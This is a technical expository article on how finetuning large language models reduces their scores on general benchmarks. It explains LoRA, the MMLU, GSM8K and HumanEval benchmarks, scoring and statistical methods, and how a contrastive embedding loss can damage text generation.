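# Loss of general capability when large language models are finetuned for a new objective

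## What finetuning changes and what general benchmarks test

Large language models acquire most of their abilities during pretraining, a long first phase of training in which they learn to predict text from a very large and varied collection. Developers then usually finetune the model, which means training it further on a smaller dataset or towards a new objective, to suit a particular use such as following instructions, answering medical questions, or turning documents into lists of numbers that a search engine can compare. Finetuning often achieves its purpose but also lowers the model's scores on broad tests of knowledge and reasoning unrelated to that purpose.

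Researchers call such a drop in benchmark scores forgetting, whether the knowledge is gone from the model or only harder to retrieve. Retention, measured by the same scores, is how much of the earlier capability remains. Researchers disagree about both the size of the loss and its cause. Most of the controlled experiments use open models, whose weights anyone can download, with roughly 1 to 14 billion parameters.

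### From text to next-token probabilities

A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are common words and pieces of words. Alibaba's open Qwen3 models have a vocabulary of 151,669 tokens, according to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025). The model looks up a vector (a list of numbers, often a few thousand long) for each token and passes these vectors through a stack of layers, 36 in the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3. Within a layer, a component called attention mixes in information from earlier tokens, and another component transforms each token's vector on its own. Both mainly multiply vectors by weight matrices, which are large tables of learned numbers. The last layer's output vector for each token is the model's internal state at that point in the text, and it reflects that token and everything before it.

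An internal state is not yet a prediction. The language-modeling head, a final matrix with one row for each token in the vocabulary, turns it into one. Multiplying the state by row *i* gives a score z_i for token *i*, and a function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

P(next token is *i*) = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

To generate text, the system picks a token from this distribution, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the whole computation again. A model that produces embeddings needs only the internal states, not the head. The three smallest Qwen3 models, with up to 4 billion parameters, use the same matrix for the head and the table of input vectors, so any training that changes the input vectors also changes how the model predicts tokens. The dense models with 8 billion or more parameters use separate matrices.

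Pretraining repeatedly adjusts all these weights to raise the probability of the actual next token. Qwen3's pretraining used about 36 trillion tokens in 119 languages and dialects. Knowledge of spelling, chemistry and arithmetic helps with prediction, and it is all stored in the same matrices.

### What finetuning does to the weights

Finetuning starts from the pretrained weights and moves them. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, write the starting weights as Φ0 and the finished ones as Φ0 + ΔΦ. Given a set of prompts *x* with desired answers *y*, ordinary finetuning looks for the weights Φ that maximize

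Σ_(x,y) Σ_t log P_Φ(y_t | x, y_<t)

which is the log-probability of each answer token, given the prompt and the answer so far, added up over the dataset. At every step the training program works out how a tiny change in each weight would affect this sum for a handful of examples, and shifts the weights a little in the direction that raises it. The learning rate sets how far. The formula contains no term for anything the model could do beforehand. A weight that also matters for French grammar goes wherever the new examples push it.

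Full finetuning lets every weight move, so ΔΦ contains as many numbers as the model itself: 175 billion for GPT-3, the OpenAI model that Hu and colleagues used as their largest case. Their alternative, low-rank adaptation or LoRA, freezes each original matrix W0 and trains a small correction to it:

W = W0 + BA

If W0 has *d* rows and *k* columns, then B is a *d* × *r* matrix and A is an *r* × *k* matrix, where *r* is a small rank chosen by the experimenter. The correction therefore has *r* × (*d* + *k*) trainable numbers. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and a rank of 8 as typical examples. With those values, LoRA trains 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536 numbers, about 0.4% of the 16,777,216 in the full matrix. B starts as all zeros, so at the first step the model behaves exactly like the pretrained one. On GPT-3, with a rank of 4 and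 corrections to only two kinds of attention matrix, Hu and colleagues cut the file for each new task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

A LoRA-trained model can forget too, even though LoRA freezes the original weights. While the correction BA is in place, every input goes through W0 + BA, including questions unrelated to the new task. Subtracting BA restores the original weights.

### Kinds of finetuning

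Supervised finetuning (SFT) trains the model to predict, token by token, example answers that a person or another model wrote. It keeps the pretraining objective but changes the data. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) finetuned GPT-3 this way on school arithmetic in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*.

Contrastive finetuning also changes the objective. The model processes a text, and one vector taken from its internal states (such as the last token's state or an average) serves as the text's embedding. Training moves the embeddings of matching pairs, such as a question and the passage that answers it, closer together and those of non-matching pairs further apart. In its plain form, this procedure does not reward the model for keeping its ability to predict text.

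Preference-based finetuning uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, with a judgment about which answer in each pair is better. Training makes the better answer more probable relative to the worse one, often with a penalty that grows as the model's output probabilities drift from the starting model's. KL divergence is the usual measure of that drift.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a program or a second model scores them, and training raises the probability of the ones that scored well. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model from January 2025, made one version of this method prominent. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes that version as comparing groups of generated outputs against predefined rules. This training is on-policy, meaning that the text comes from the model in its current state, whereas supervised finetuning (SFT) on somebody else's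 answers is off-policy.

Finished chat models have usually been through several rounds of finetuning. The larger Qwen3 models went through supervised finetuning (SFT) on long worked solutions, then reinforcement learning on mathematics and code, then more finetuning on a mixture of data, and then a broader round of reinforcement learning. An experimenter who finetunes an open model may therefore start from a base model, which has only been pretrained, or from one that has already had a good deal of finetuning.

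### Catastrophic forgetting

The problem is older than language models. In 1989 Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained a small neural network on the 17 single-digit addition problems that involve a one until it got them all right, then trained it on the 17 that involve a two. After a single round of training on the second set, the network could no longer solve the first. At first it even got 2 + 1 and 1 + 2 wrong, though both problems were in both sets. McCloskey and Cohen called this effect catastrophic interference. It is also known as catastrophic forgetting. In 1990 Roger Ratcliff reported it in both small and large network models of recognition memory.

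McCloskey and Cohen also trained a network on two lists of paired items. It learned both lists readily when training mixed them, but forgot the first almost completely when the second came afterwards. The network therefore had room for both, and the forgetting happened because later training changed weights that the first list depended on. Researchers call the tension between retaining old material and learning new material the stability–plasticity dilemma. A lookup table keeps its old entries when someone adds a new one, but it cannot generalize to cases it does not contain. A neural network can generalize because many facts share its weights, but this sharing also means that training on new facts can disrupt old ones.

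The 1989 result may not fully apply to modern language models, because the networks it tested had learned almost nothing beforehand. Ken McRae and Phil Hetherington found in 1993 that a network interfered with itself much less if it had first trained on a broad sample of the domain, since new items then tended to fit regularities it already knew. A pretrained language model is an extreme case of such a network. Researchers still use "catastrophic forgetting" for both total collapse and losses of a few points, so the measured loss is more informative than the term.

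### What the benchmarks contain

To detect forgetting, experimenters run the same general tests before and after finetuning. Six of them come up again and again.

MMLU is the most common general benchmark. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, collected 15,908 four-option questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law and medicine, mostly from practice exams. An easy question is how many numbers are in the list 25, 26, ..., 100, with the options 75, 76, 22 and 23 (the answer is 76). In the original procedure, the model reads up to five solved examples and then the question, and its answer is whichever of the tokens A, B, C and D it gives the highest probability, so it doesn't generate any text. Random guessing scores about 25%. Hendrycks and colleagues estimated expert accuracy at about 89.8%, partly by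 educated guess, while untrained online workers scored 34.5%.

GSM8K has about 8,500 arithmetic word problems, roughly 1,000 of them reserved for testing, that take two to eight steps to solve. In one, Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies and shares them among 16 people, and the model has to work out that each person gets six. The model writes out its solution, and although only the final number is scored, writing the steps helps the model get it right. When Cobbe and colleagues finetuned a 6-billion-parameter model to give the answer without the steps, its score dropped from 20.6% to 5.2%. They estimated that under 2% of the problems contain serious errors, although one of the three examples they print is itself wrong (six people at a party drink 22 of 36 sodas, and the answer key has 11 left over instead of 14). Such errors slightly lower the score a model can get by answering correctly,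 but they don't bias a comparison between two versions of one model marked against the same key.

BBH, short for BIG-Bench Hard, tests many other kinds of reasoning. Its makers took 23 tasks from a collection of 204, choosing ones on which no language model had then beaten the average human rater, and kept up to 250 questions from each, for 6,511 in all (*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, 2026). The tasks involve dates, word order, humour and logical deduction, among other things. In the simplest questions, the model evaluates an expression such as "(not True) or False", which is False. Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues (2025), in *BIG-Bench Extra Hard*, point out that eight of the 23 tasks have only two possible answers and another five have at most five, so a model can get a fair number right by guessing. A BBH score of 40% therefore shows less reasoning ability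 than it appears to, and a fall to 40% may be a greater loss than it appears.

DROP supplies a Wikipedia passage with each question, so it depends less on stored facts. Dua, Wang and colleagues (2019) had crowd workers write 96,567 questions that require counting, sorting or arithmetic on details in the passage. One passage mentions a painting that sold for $16.3 million against a high estimate of $12 million, and the question is how many dollars above that estimate it sold for. DROP scores answers with F1, which measures word overlap between the model's answer and the reference answer, and gives zero if the numbers don't match.

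HumanEval, introduced in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021), tests programming with 164 small, handwritten Python problems. Each has a description and a set of unit tests, 7.7 on average. One problem is to write a function that adds 1 to every element of a list. A solution counts if it passes all the tests, however it is written. The usual score, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. If *c* out of *n* sampled programs pass, Chen and colleagues estimate pass@k for each problem as 1 − C(n−c, k)/C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. For a single attempt, this is c/n. With only 164 problems, each one contributes up to 0.6 of a percentage point to the overall score.

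IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions about the form of its answer. In *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*, Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023) built 541 prompts from 25 types of instruction that a short program can check, such as a word limit or a ban on commas. A typical prompt asks who built the first artificial ice rink and requires a reply of under 487 words. The program counts the words but doesn't check whether the name is right. A second, looser score disregards stray formatting and an introductory or closing line. A model could therefore score lower on IFEval after finetuning without losing any knowledge, or lose knowledge without scoring lower.

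Embedding models don't write answers, so they need a different sort of test. The standard one is *MTEB* (Muennighoff, Tazi and colleagues, 2022), which brings together 58 datasets in eight kinds of task. In retrieval tasks, the embeddings are used to rank a collection of documents for each query, and the score is higher when the relevant documents are nearer the top. Semantic similarity tasks measure how well the cosine similarity between two sentences' embeddings tracks human ratings of how alike the sentences are (*Balancing hierarchical representation and quantization*, 2026). Other tasks sort texts into groups or train a simple classifier on the embeddings. A later extension, *MMTEB* (2025), is more multilingual and adds retrieval with detailed instructions. According to Stanford HAI, the best average score on the English version reached about 76 in 2025, some 11 points higher than in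 2023. When a model is finetuned to produce embeddings, the rise in its MTEB score measures its gain on the new task, but not whether it can still answer a question.

### Why MMLU is still in use

MMLU no longer separates the leading models well. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) reports scores of 43.9% for GPT-3 in 2020, 86.4% for GPT-4 in 2023, and 91.8% for OpenAI's o1 in late 2024, which is above the expert estimate. Developers of the newest models have largely stopped reporting MMLU scores, and *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) found none for GPT-5.6 or Claude Opus 5. MMLU-Pro, a harder successor with ten options per question, is also becoming less useful for comparing top models, with the top 15 all above 87% by early 2026. Many other benchmarks also have this problem. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) rated 29 of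 60 language-model benchmarks as highly saturated, meaning that they no longer separate the best systems well.

A retention check compares a model's scores before and after finetuning, so the starting score must be far enough above chance for a drop to show. In 2020 MMLU was unsuitable for checking small models, because every version of GPT-3 up to 13 billion parameters scored about 25%, the level expected from guessing. Open models have since scored well above that. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* gives 78.7% for Google's Gemma 3 base model with 27 billion parameters and 83.6% for Qwen3's with 32 billion, and the Qwen team used MMLU, GSM8K and BBH to evaluate its base models at every size. MMLU is also not too easy for open models in every subject. In records of 4,272 models from an archived public leaderboard, *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* (2026) found average accuracy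 below 50% on most items in subjects such as high-school mathematics and abstract algebra.

MMLU also takes little compute to run, since the original procedure needs only one prediction per question, and years of published scores exist for comparison. But it is a narrow test of whether a model has retained its general capability. A finetuned model can still rank the correct letter first after it has become worse at writing proofs or working programs, which is a good reason to run GSM8K or HumanEval as well.

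## How scores before and after finetuning are compared

A retention test must use the same questions, prompt template, answer length limit and marking program before and after finetuning. Otherwise, the difference between the scores mixes the effect of finetuning with that of changing the test. The "before" score must come from the model that the experimenter finetuned. If that was a chat model, the comparison is with that chat model, not the base model it came from.

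Many researchers run these tests with the LM Evaluation Harness, an open-source program with many benchmarks. According to its documentation, lm-evaluation-harness' *Concepts & Architecture*, the harness turns each row of a dataset into a prompt and sends it to the model, which returns either probabilities or written text. A filter extracts the answer from any written text, a scorer compares it with the answer key, and the harness averages the scores. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), who develop the harness, recommend publishing the exact prompts and code in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*. The harness can also save the score for every item.

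Suppose a model's score falls from 60% to 57% after finetuning. The difference is 3 percentage points, the relative drop is 3/60 or 5%, and retention is 95%. A fall from 30% to 27% is also 3 points, but it is a relative drop of 10%. Many papers average the differences or the relative drops over a suite of benchmarks, so "a 5% drop" can mean 5 percentage points or 5% of the original score.

### Likelihood scoring and generated-answer scoring

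Likelihood scoring never asks the model to write anything. For a prompt *x* and a possible answer *a* made up of tokens a_1, a_2 and so on, the harness adds up the log-probabilities of the answer's tokens:

log P(a | x) = Σ_t log P(a_t | x, a_<t)

The harness adds up the log-probabilities of the tokens in each listed option and takes the option with the highest total as the model's answer. *OLMES* (2024), a proposed standard for such tests, distinguishes two versions. In one, the prompt lists the options and the harness compares the probabilities of their letters, as in the original MMLU procedure. In the other, called cloze scoring, the prompt contains only the question and the harness compares the probabilities of the answers' full texts. Cloze scoring favours short answers because every extra token lowers the total. Ten tokens with a probability of 0.5 each have a combined probability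 of about 0.001, while two tokens with a probability of 0.1 each have a combined probability of 0.01. The harness therefore also reports a version that divides each total by the answer's length.

Generated-answer scoring lets the model write until it stops or reaches a length limit. A pattern-matching rule then searches the output for the answer, such as a letter after the words "the answer is", and compares it with the answer key. GSM8K needs this method because its questions have no answer options.

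The two methods can give a badly damaged model very different scores. If finetuning left a model able to produce only commas, it might give the comma a probability of 0.999 on an MMLU question, the letter B 0.000007, and A, C and D even less. Likelihood scoring compares only the four letters, so it records B. If the tiny differences between the letters have nothing to do with the question, the chosen letter is right about a quarter of the time, and the model scores about 25%. Under generated-answer scoring, the rule finds no letter in the output and marks every item wrong, so the model scores 0%. If the model scored 60% by both methods before finetuning, it has lost about 35 points under likelihood scoring and 60 under generated-answer scoring.

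Suppose a model scores 60% on a multiple-choice test before finetuning. If it still ranks the right letter first on the same questions afterwards but can no longer write an answer, it would score 60% under likelihood scoring and 0% under generated-answer scoring. Using both methods helps to distinguish lost knowledge from an inability to write answers.

Whether a model that gives no usable answer scores zero depends on the marking code. When *ABCD* (2026) finds no answer in a model's text, it picks an option at random, so a model that writes nothing usable scores at chance level. The *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025) describes an MMLU test that takes the model's most probable token or, if that is not a valid letter, the most probable of A, B, C and D. This test also has a floor of about 25%.

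Likelihood scoring can also give a misleadingly low score for an undamaged model. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) scored one set of weights, recorded as Qwen3-14B, on 1,000 MMLU questions in four ways. Generated answers scored 77.2% without solved examples and 75.2% with five. Likelihood scoring gave 75.8% on a plain prompt, but 21.1% when Verma put the question inside the model's chat template (the fixed markers that separate the user's turn from the model's) and compared the answer letters at the first position of the reply. The model did not reliably start its reply with the answer letter. This kind of likelihood scoring differed from generated answers by 12.6 points for Llama-3.1-8B and 1.6 points for Mistral-7B. A near-chance score after finetuning therefore needs checking with a second scoring method before anyone concludes that the model has forgotten the material.

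### Correcting for chance

Suppose a model knows the answer to a share *k* of the items and guesses evenly on the rest. With a chance level *c*, which is 25% on a four-option test, its expected score is s = k + (1 − k)c. Solving for *k* gives the usual correction:

k = (s − c)/(1 − c)

If a model's score falls from 60% to 40%, it has lost a third of its raw score (20/60). Correcting for a chance score of 25% gives a starting score of (0.60 − 0.25)/0.75 = 0.467 and a final score of (0.40 − 0.25)/0.75 = 0.20, so the model has lost 57% of its score above chance. If the score instead falls from 60% to 25%, the model keeps 42% of its raw score but has no measurable capability left on the test.

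The correction crudely assumes that a model either knows an answer or guesses among all the options. A model with partial knowledge, which can rule out two of four options and guesses between the others, has an expected score of 50% on such items, but the formula treats this as knowing a third of the answers. The value of *c* must also suit the test, since it is close to zero on GSM8K and varies between the tasks in BBH. On multiple-choice items with generated answers, a model that often gives no answer can score well below 25%, which makes the corrected score negative. The formula applies only to a total score, so counting the individual items a model has lost needs a separate correction for lucky guesses.

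### Sampling error and paired items

A benchmark contains only some of the questions its makers could have asked, and another selection would have given a slightly different score. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the *n* items as a random draw from a much larger pool. If each item is simply right or wrong, the standard error of a score *s* is

SE = √(s(1 − s)/n)

The MMLU test set has 14,042 items, so a score of 60% has a standard error of about 0.4 points. HumanEval has 164 problems, so a score of 50% has a standard error of about 3.9 points. The 95% confidence interval for that HumanEval score, 1.96 standard errors either way, is about 42% to 58%.

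The simple formula for the standard error assumes that the items are independent. But DROP has many questions about each passage, and a model that misreads a passage is likely to get several of them wrong. Using results from Anthropic's models, Miller found a standard error of 1.34 points on DROP after accounting for this dependence, compared with 0.44 from the simple formula.

For a difference between two independent scores, the standard error is √(SE_before² + SE_after²). A retention test can do better, because both models answer the same items and mostly agree on them. Take 1,000 items, of which finetuning turns 80 from right to wrong and 50 from wrong to right. The net fall is 30 items, or 3.0 points. Writing *b* for the items lost and *g* for the items gained, the paired standard error is

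SE_paired = √( [ (b + g)/n − ((b − g)/n)² ] / n )

which gives √((0.130 − 0.0009)/1,000), or about 1.1 points. If the score went from 60% to 57%, treating the two runs as independent gives about 2.2 points instead. The 95% interval for the fall is 0.8 to 5.2 points with pairing. Without it, the interval runs from a gain of 1.3 points to a loss of 7.3, and the experimenter could not tell whether the model had become worse at all.

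Only the 130 items whose results changed can show whether finetuning helped or hurt. If finetuning had done no net harm, each change would be as likely to be a gain as a loss, like the toss of a fair coin, and 80 or more losses would occur only about once in 200 tries. This calculation is a one-sided form of a test that the statistician Quinn McNemar published in 1947. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) applies the test to models altered to run more efficiently. One such alteration of Llama-3.1 8B lowered the average score by only 0.79 points, but chance would produce so large an excess of losses over gains only about twice in 100,000 tries.

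How small a fall a benchmark can detect depends on its size and on how many items change. *Pre-Registering the Detectable Effect* (2026) calculates that with 500 items, 10% of which change, a true difference has to be about 4.0 points for a paired test to detect it four times out of five. The general formula is roughly 2.8 × √(share of items that change/n). It gives these values for five of the common benchmarks:

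| Benchmark | Items | Standard error of one score at 50% (points) | Smallest fall detectable if 10% of items change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 14,042 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| BBH | 6,511 | 0.6 | 1.1 |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 1.4 | 2.4 |
| IFEval | 541 | 2.1 | 3.8 |
| HumanEval | 164 | 3.9 | 6.9 |

In *Synthesis by Design* (2025), finetuning the 7-billion-parameter Qwen-2 on mathematics lowered its score on MATH, a set of competition problems, from 46.2% to 39.7%. About 9.1% of the items went from right to wrong, so about 2.6% must have gone from wrong to right. The paper treats the 9.1% as a rate of forgetting, but some answers change even when the model hasn't. Kübler and colleagues point out that rounding errors, which vary with the hardware, the software and the batch in which a question is processed, can change what a model writes. The net fall of 6.5 points is therefore a safer estimate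 of the loss.

A useful check is to run the unchanged model twice and count how many marks differ. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes such a check in its method, and cites a finding by Messing that the standard errors from typical evaluation pipelines are 40 to 60% too small. A correct standard error still covers only the choice of test items. Finetuning again with the examples in another order might retain more or less general capability, and this variation can be measured only by repeating the finetuning run.

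### Prompts, answer formats and practice

The same prompt can favor either the original or the finetuned model. Biderman and colleagues tested GPT-NeoX-20B, an older open model, on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. It scored 72.4% with cloze scoring but 26.5%, roughly chance level, when the prompt listed lettered options. The model had the knowledge but did not follow the lettered format. On the harder ARC-Challenge questions, Mistral-7B scored 72.4% with lettered options and 50.1% with cloze scoring. If finetuning changes which format suits a model, its score will change even if its knowledge of science stays the same.

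The order of the solved examples in a prompt can matter almost as much. Verma gave Qwen3-8B the same five examples in five different orders and got MMLU scores from 35.8% to 69.8%. This is a reason to average scores over several prompts, although five orders on one model do not show how common such swings are. *Models Know Models Best* (2026) averages over five random draws of its solved examples.

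When a test scores generated answers, a length limit can also lower the score in a way that looks like forgetting. Verma found that Qwen3-8B scored 93.2% on GSM8K with a limit of 1,024 tokens and 51.6% with a limit of 256, which cut off 59% of its answers. With "thinking" mode on and the same 256-token limit, it scored 8.4%, because it used all its tokens on reasoning before answering. Finetuning on long worked solutions could likewise make a model's answers too long for the limit. Reporting how many answers hit the limit would reveal this.

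The rule used to extract answers can also introduce error. Verma marked one fixed set of GSM8K answers with three rules and got scores of 54.6%, 87.9% and 90.4%. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues, 2026) compared rule-based marking with a large model's judgments for 36 models on 15 tasks. The large model's judgments agreed with human markers 97.5% of the time. The rules understated Llama-3 8B's multiple-choice accuracy by 23.3 points but barely affected Gemma-3 4B's. If the error can differ that much between two models, it can also differ between one model before and after finetuning. A small model trained in the same study to mark answers was right on 98.5% of MMLU items, compared with 88.1% for the rules.

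*EuroLLM-22B* (2026) argues that minor formatting differences should affect scores on tests such as IFEval but not on others. In the paper's check, Llama-3.3-70B scored 84% on MMLU questions with rule-based marking and 89% with human marking.

Finetuning can also raise a benchmark score by giving the model practice at the format. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) finetuned base models from before November 2023 on about 100,000 questions from other multiple-choice tests, which raised the models' MMLU scores by 8.6 points on average. They then gave the original and the finetuned models the same further practice, and the gap between the models shrank to 0.6 points, so most of the gain had come from familiarity with the task. A model finetuned on multiple-choice medical questions could therefore forget some history and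 law and still keep the same MMLU score.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues recommend giving all models the same practice before testing them. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) objects that the result depends heavily on the choice of practice data, and that the training questions supplied with MMLU mostly test reading comprehension, while the test itself covers general knowledge. In a retention test, practice may also restore an ability that finetuning had suppressed, in which case the scores would measure what the finetuned model could recover, not how well it works as it stands.

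### What an average can hide

An average across benchmarks can hide the loss of one capability. If a model scores 60% on each of six benchmarks and finetuning reduces its coding score to zero while the other five stay the same, the average falls to 50%. It would also fall to 50% if every score dropped by 10 points, but losing the ability to write code is a different problem from getting slightly worse at everything. Gains can hide losses as well, since a 10-point rise in arithmetic cancels a 10-point fall in programming. Single rules that choose training settings by combining new-task gain with retention have the same problem.

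MMLU is itself an average, and researchers compute it in different ways. The official script counts every question equally, while some researchers average the scores of the 57 subjects. Biderman and colleagues report that this choice can change the result by several points. Reporting a separate score and standard error for each benchmark avoids most of these problems, although results on small benchmarks are then hard to interpret. Verma compared Qwen3-14B with a compressed copy and found changes of −0.7 points on MMLU, +0.6 on GSM8K and −3.0 on HumanEval. The HumanEval drop amounts to five programs out of 164, which is well within sampling error.

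### Loss on general text

Some researchers skip benchmarks and measure how well the finetuned model still predicts ordinary text. They take a sample of web pages or encyclopedia articles with *N* tokens in all and compute the average loss:

L = −(1/N) Σ_t log P(x_t | x_<t)

Perplexity is exp(L), where L is the average cross-entropy loss per token. A perplexity of 10 corresponds to the uncertainty of choosing among ten equally likely tokens, on average. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) defines forgetting as the finetuned model's loss on its pretraining data, and *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection* (2025) tracks the same quantity during training.

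Perplexity has no floor set by guessing, as multiple-choice accuracy does, and it needs no rule for extracting answers. Because every token contributes to it, it can register small changes. It also reveals when general language modeling has collapsed. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) finetuned models on a reasoning task and then measured their perplexity on Wikipedia text. Full finetuning had destroyed their general language modeling, while LoRA had largely preserved it.

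Loss may track other abilities. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites evidence that models with the same perplexity have the same capabilities, even when their sizes and designs differ, as long as they were pretrained on the same data. Finetuning adds new data, so it breaks that condition.

Elhady, Agirre and Artetxe (2025), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models under Continued Pretraining for Language Adaptation*, show that a model can predict text in a new language well and still lose much of its ability to learn from examples in its prompt. They trained Llama 2 7B further on Basque text, once with 20% English mixed in and once without. The two versions predicted new Basque text almost equally well, with perplexities of 3.35 and 3.58. But on a test of inferring a simple pattern from a few examples, such as picking the largest of three numbers, the version with English scored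 43.4%, close to the original model's 44.7%, while the version without English scored 20.1%. With the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, the version without English had slightly lower perplexity (2.79 against 2.82) but scored only 35.2% on Basque multiple-choice tests, against 42.5% for the version with English. These perplexities were measured on Basque, so loss on English text might still have revealed the damage.

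Averaging over tokens is one reason perplexity can miss a loss of knowledge. Suppose one token in a thousand contains a fact, and finetuning cuts the model's probability for the right token there from 0.5 to 0.05. The loss on that token rises by log 10, or 2.3, but the average loss rises by only 0.0023, which increases perplexity by about 0.2%. Perplexity can also rise when no knowledge has been lost. A model trained to write short, polite replies may predict encyclopedia prose less well because its predictions have shifted toward a different style, even though it can answer the same questions as before.

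Measuring loss on general text requires a language-modeling head, as do both ways of scoring a benchmark. If an embedding model's head has been removed, the experimenter must reattach it before testing.

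## The case that the new objective causes the loss: contrastive finetuning

Some of the largest recorded losses follow contrastive finetuning. Chat models that could answer most MMLU questions have scored zero on the same test after being trained to produce embeddings. One explanation is that the objective rewards useful embeddings but not preserving the model's ability to write well.

Researchers often treat it as settled that contrastive finetuning causes the loss. *Reasoning Quality Matters* (2026) states that models lose their ability to generate text after embedding-only training, citing a 2024 paper. *CAFe* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) attributes the loss to both the training method and a common change to the model's attention. It also points out that the developers of VLM2Vec, an embedding model for images and text, had not investigated how their training affected the model's ability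 to generate text. Measurements before and after training are less common than such statements, and they disagree about how severe the loss is.

### The InfoNCE loss

Most contrastive finetuning uses a loss called InfoNCE. A batch contains *B* pairs, each made up of a query q_i and a document d_i that matches it, and the model turns every text into a vector. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *GRACE*, write the loss as

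L = −(1/B) Σ_i log [ exp(sim(q_i, d_i)/τ) / Σ_j exp(sim(q_i, d_j)/τ) ]

Here sim is the cosine similarity of two vectors, their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The sum over *j* covers every document in the batch, so the documents for other queries serve as the non-matching examples. The fraction in square brackets is a softmax that gives the probability of picking the right document out of the batch.

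Take a batch of three pairs and a temperature τ of 0.1. The middle columns give the similarity of each query to each passage.

| Query | Hedgehog diet | Hedgehogs in winter | Badgers in winter | Probability of the right passage | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What do hedgehogs eat? | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.88 | 0.13 |
| Where do hedgehogs spend the winter? | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.87 | 0.14 |
| Do badgers hibernate? | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.26 | 1.35 |

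The loss for the batch is the average of the last column, 0.54. Most of it comes from the badger query, which is closer to the passage about hedgehogs in winter than to its own.

The slope of a query's loss with respect to a document's similarity shows how training will change that similarity. If p_j is the probability of document *j*, the slope is (p_j − 1)/τ for the right document and p_j/τ for a wrong one. For the badger query, the slopes are −7.4 for its own passage, 7.0 for the hedgehog winter passage and 0.4 for the diet passage. Training therefore pulls the query's own passage closer, pushes the hedgehog winter passage away almost as strongly, and barely affects the diet passage.

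The temperature τ controls how much small differences count. At τ = 1, the first query would give its own passage a probability of only 0.42, although that passage is clearly the closest. *ReMatch* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) uses τ = 0.02 for image and text embeddings, and at that value the probability would be above 0.999.

Larger batches supply more wrong documents, including more that are easy to confuse with the right one. Muennighoff, Su and colleagues (2024) found in *Generative Representational Instruction Tuning* that raising the batch size from 256 to 4,096 improved the average embedding score by 1.0 point. Yu and colleagues, who match images with captions, add a second term that applies the same calculation down the columns of the table, so that the model must also pick out the right image for each caption.

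### What the loss leaves unprotected

The contrastive loss is computed only from similarities between vectors. It has no term for the next token or the language-modeling head, and many different sets of vectors have the same similarities.

Rotation is the simplest example. Suppose that training multiplied every final state *h* by the same rotation matrix R. A rotation satisfies RᵀR = I, so for any query state and document state

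(R h_q) · (R h_d) = h_qᵀ RᵀR h_d = h_q · h_d

Lengths, all cosine similarities and the loss also stay the same. This holds even if the embedding is an average over tokens, because averaging the rotated states gives the rotated average. But the head computes the score of token *i* as w_i · h, where w_i is the head's row for that token. If the head is unchanged, the score becomes w_i · R h, which is generally a different number.

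A two-dimensional example shows the effect. Let the final state after "The capital of France is" be (3, 1), and let a similar sentence have the state (2, 1). Their dot product is 7 and their lengths are √10 and √5, so their cosine similarity is 0.99. The head has one row for each of two tokens, (1, 0) for "Paris" and (0, 1) for "banana". The first sentence gives these tokens scores of 3 and 1, which softmax turns into probabilities of 88% and 12%.

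Rotating both states by 90 degrees turns (x, y) into (−y, x), so they become (−1, 3) and (−1, 2). Their dot product is still 7, their lengths are unchanged, and their cosine similarity is still 0.99. As embeddings, they are exactly as good as before. But "Paris" now scores −1 and "banana" scores 3, so the model continues "The capital of France is" with "banana" 98% of the time.

Rotating the rows of the head in the same way would restore the original answer, but the contrastive loss does not train the head to do this. Models that use one matrix for both the head and the input vectors have the same problem, because training may change that matrix, but only in ways that improve the embeddings.

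Cosine similarity also does not depend on length. If training shrank both states to a tenth of their size, "Paris" would still be the more likely token, but its probability would fall from 88% to 55%. Scores on a multiple-choice test that compares probabilities would not change, but text sampled from the model would get much worse.

These arguments show what the loss permits, but not what happens in training. A shared rotation of the states does not change the loss, so the loss neither drives the states toward one nor reverses one that arises as a side effect of other changes. A real network may also be unable to produce most rotations by adjusting its weights. Sun and colleagues say that direct InfoNCE training commonly causes the vectors to drift and change scale, but their experiments do not measure either effect.

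The two objectives can also conflict directly. Contrastive training aims to give the question "What do hedgehogs eat?" and the passage that answers it almost the same embedding, although different words would naturally follow them. If the embeddings are the last tokens' states and their cosine similarity reaches 1, one state is a scaled copy of the other, and the head must rank the same token first after both. Actual training stops well short of that, and a model that averages over tokens is less constrained, because the last tokens' states can differ even when the averages match. *Reasoning Quality Matters* similarly says that contrastive learning requires a whole text to be represented in one vector, while language modeling requires detail about the next token.

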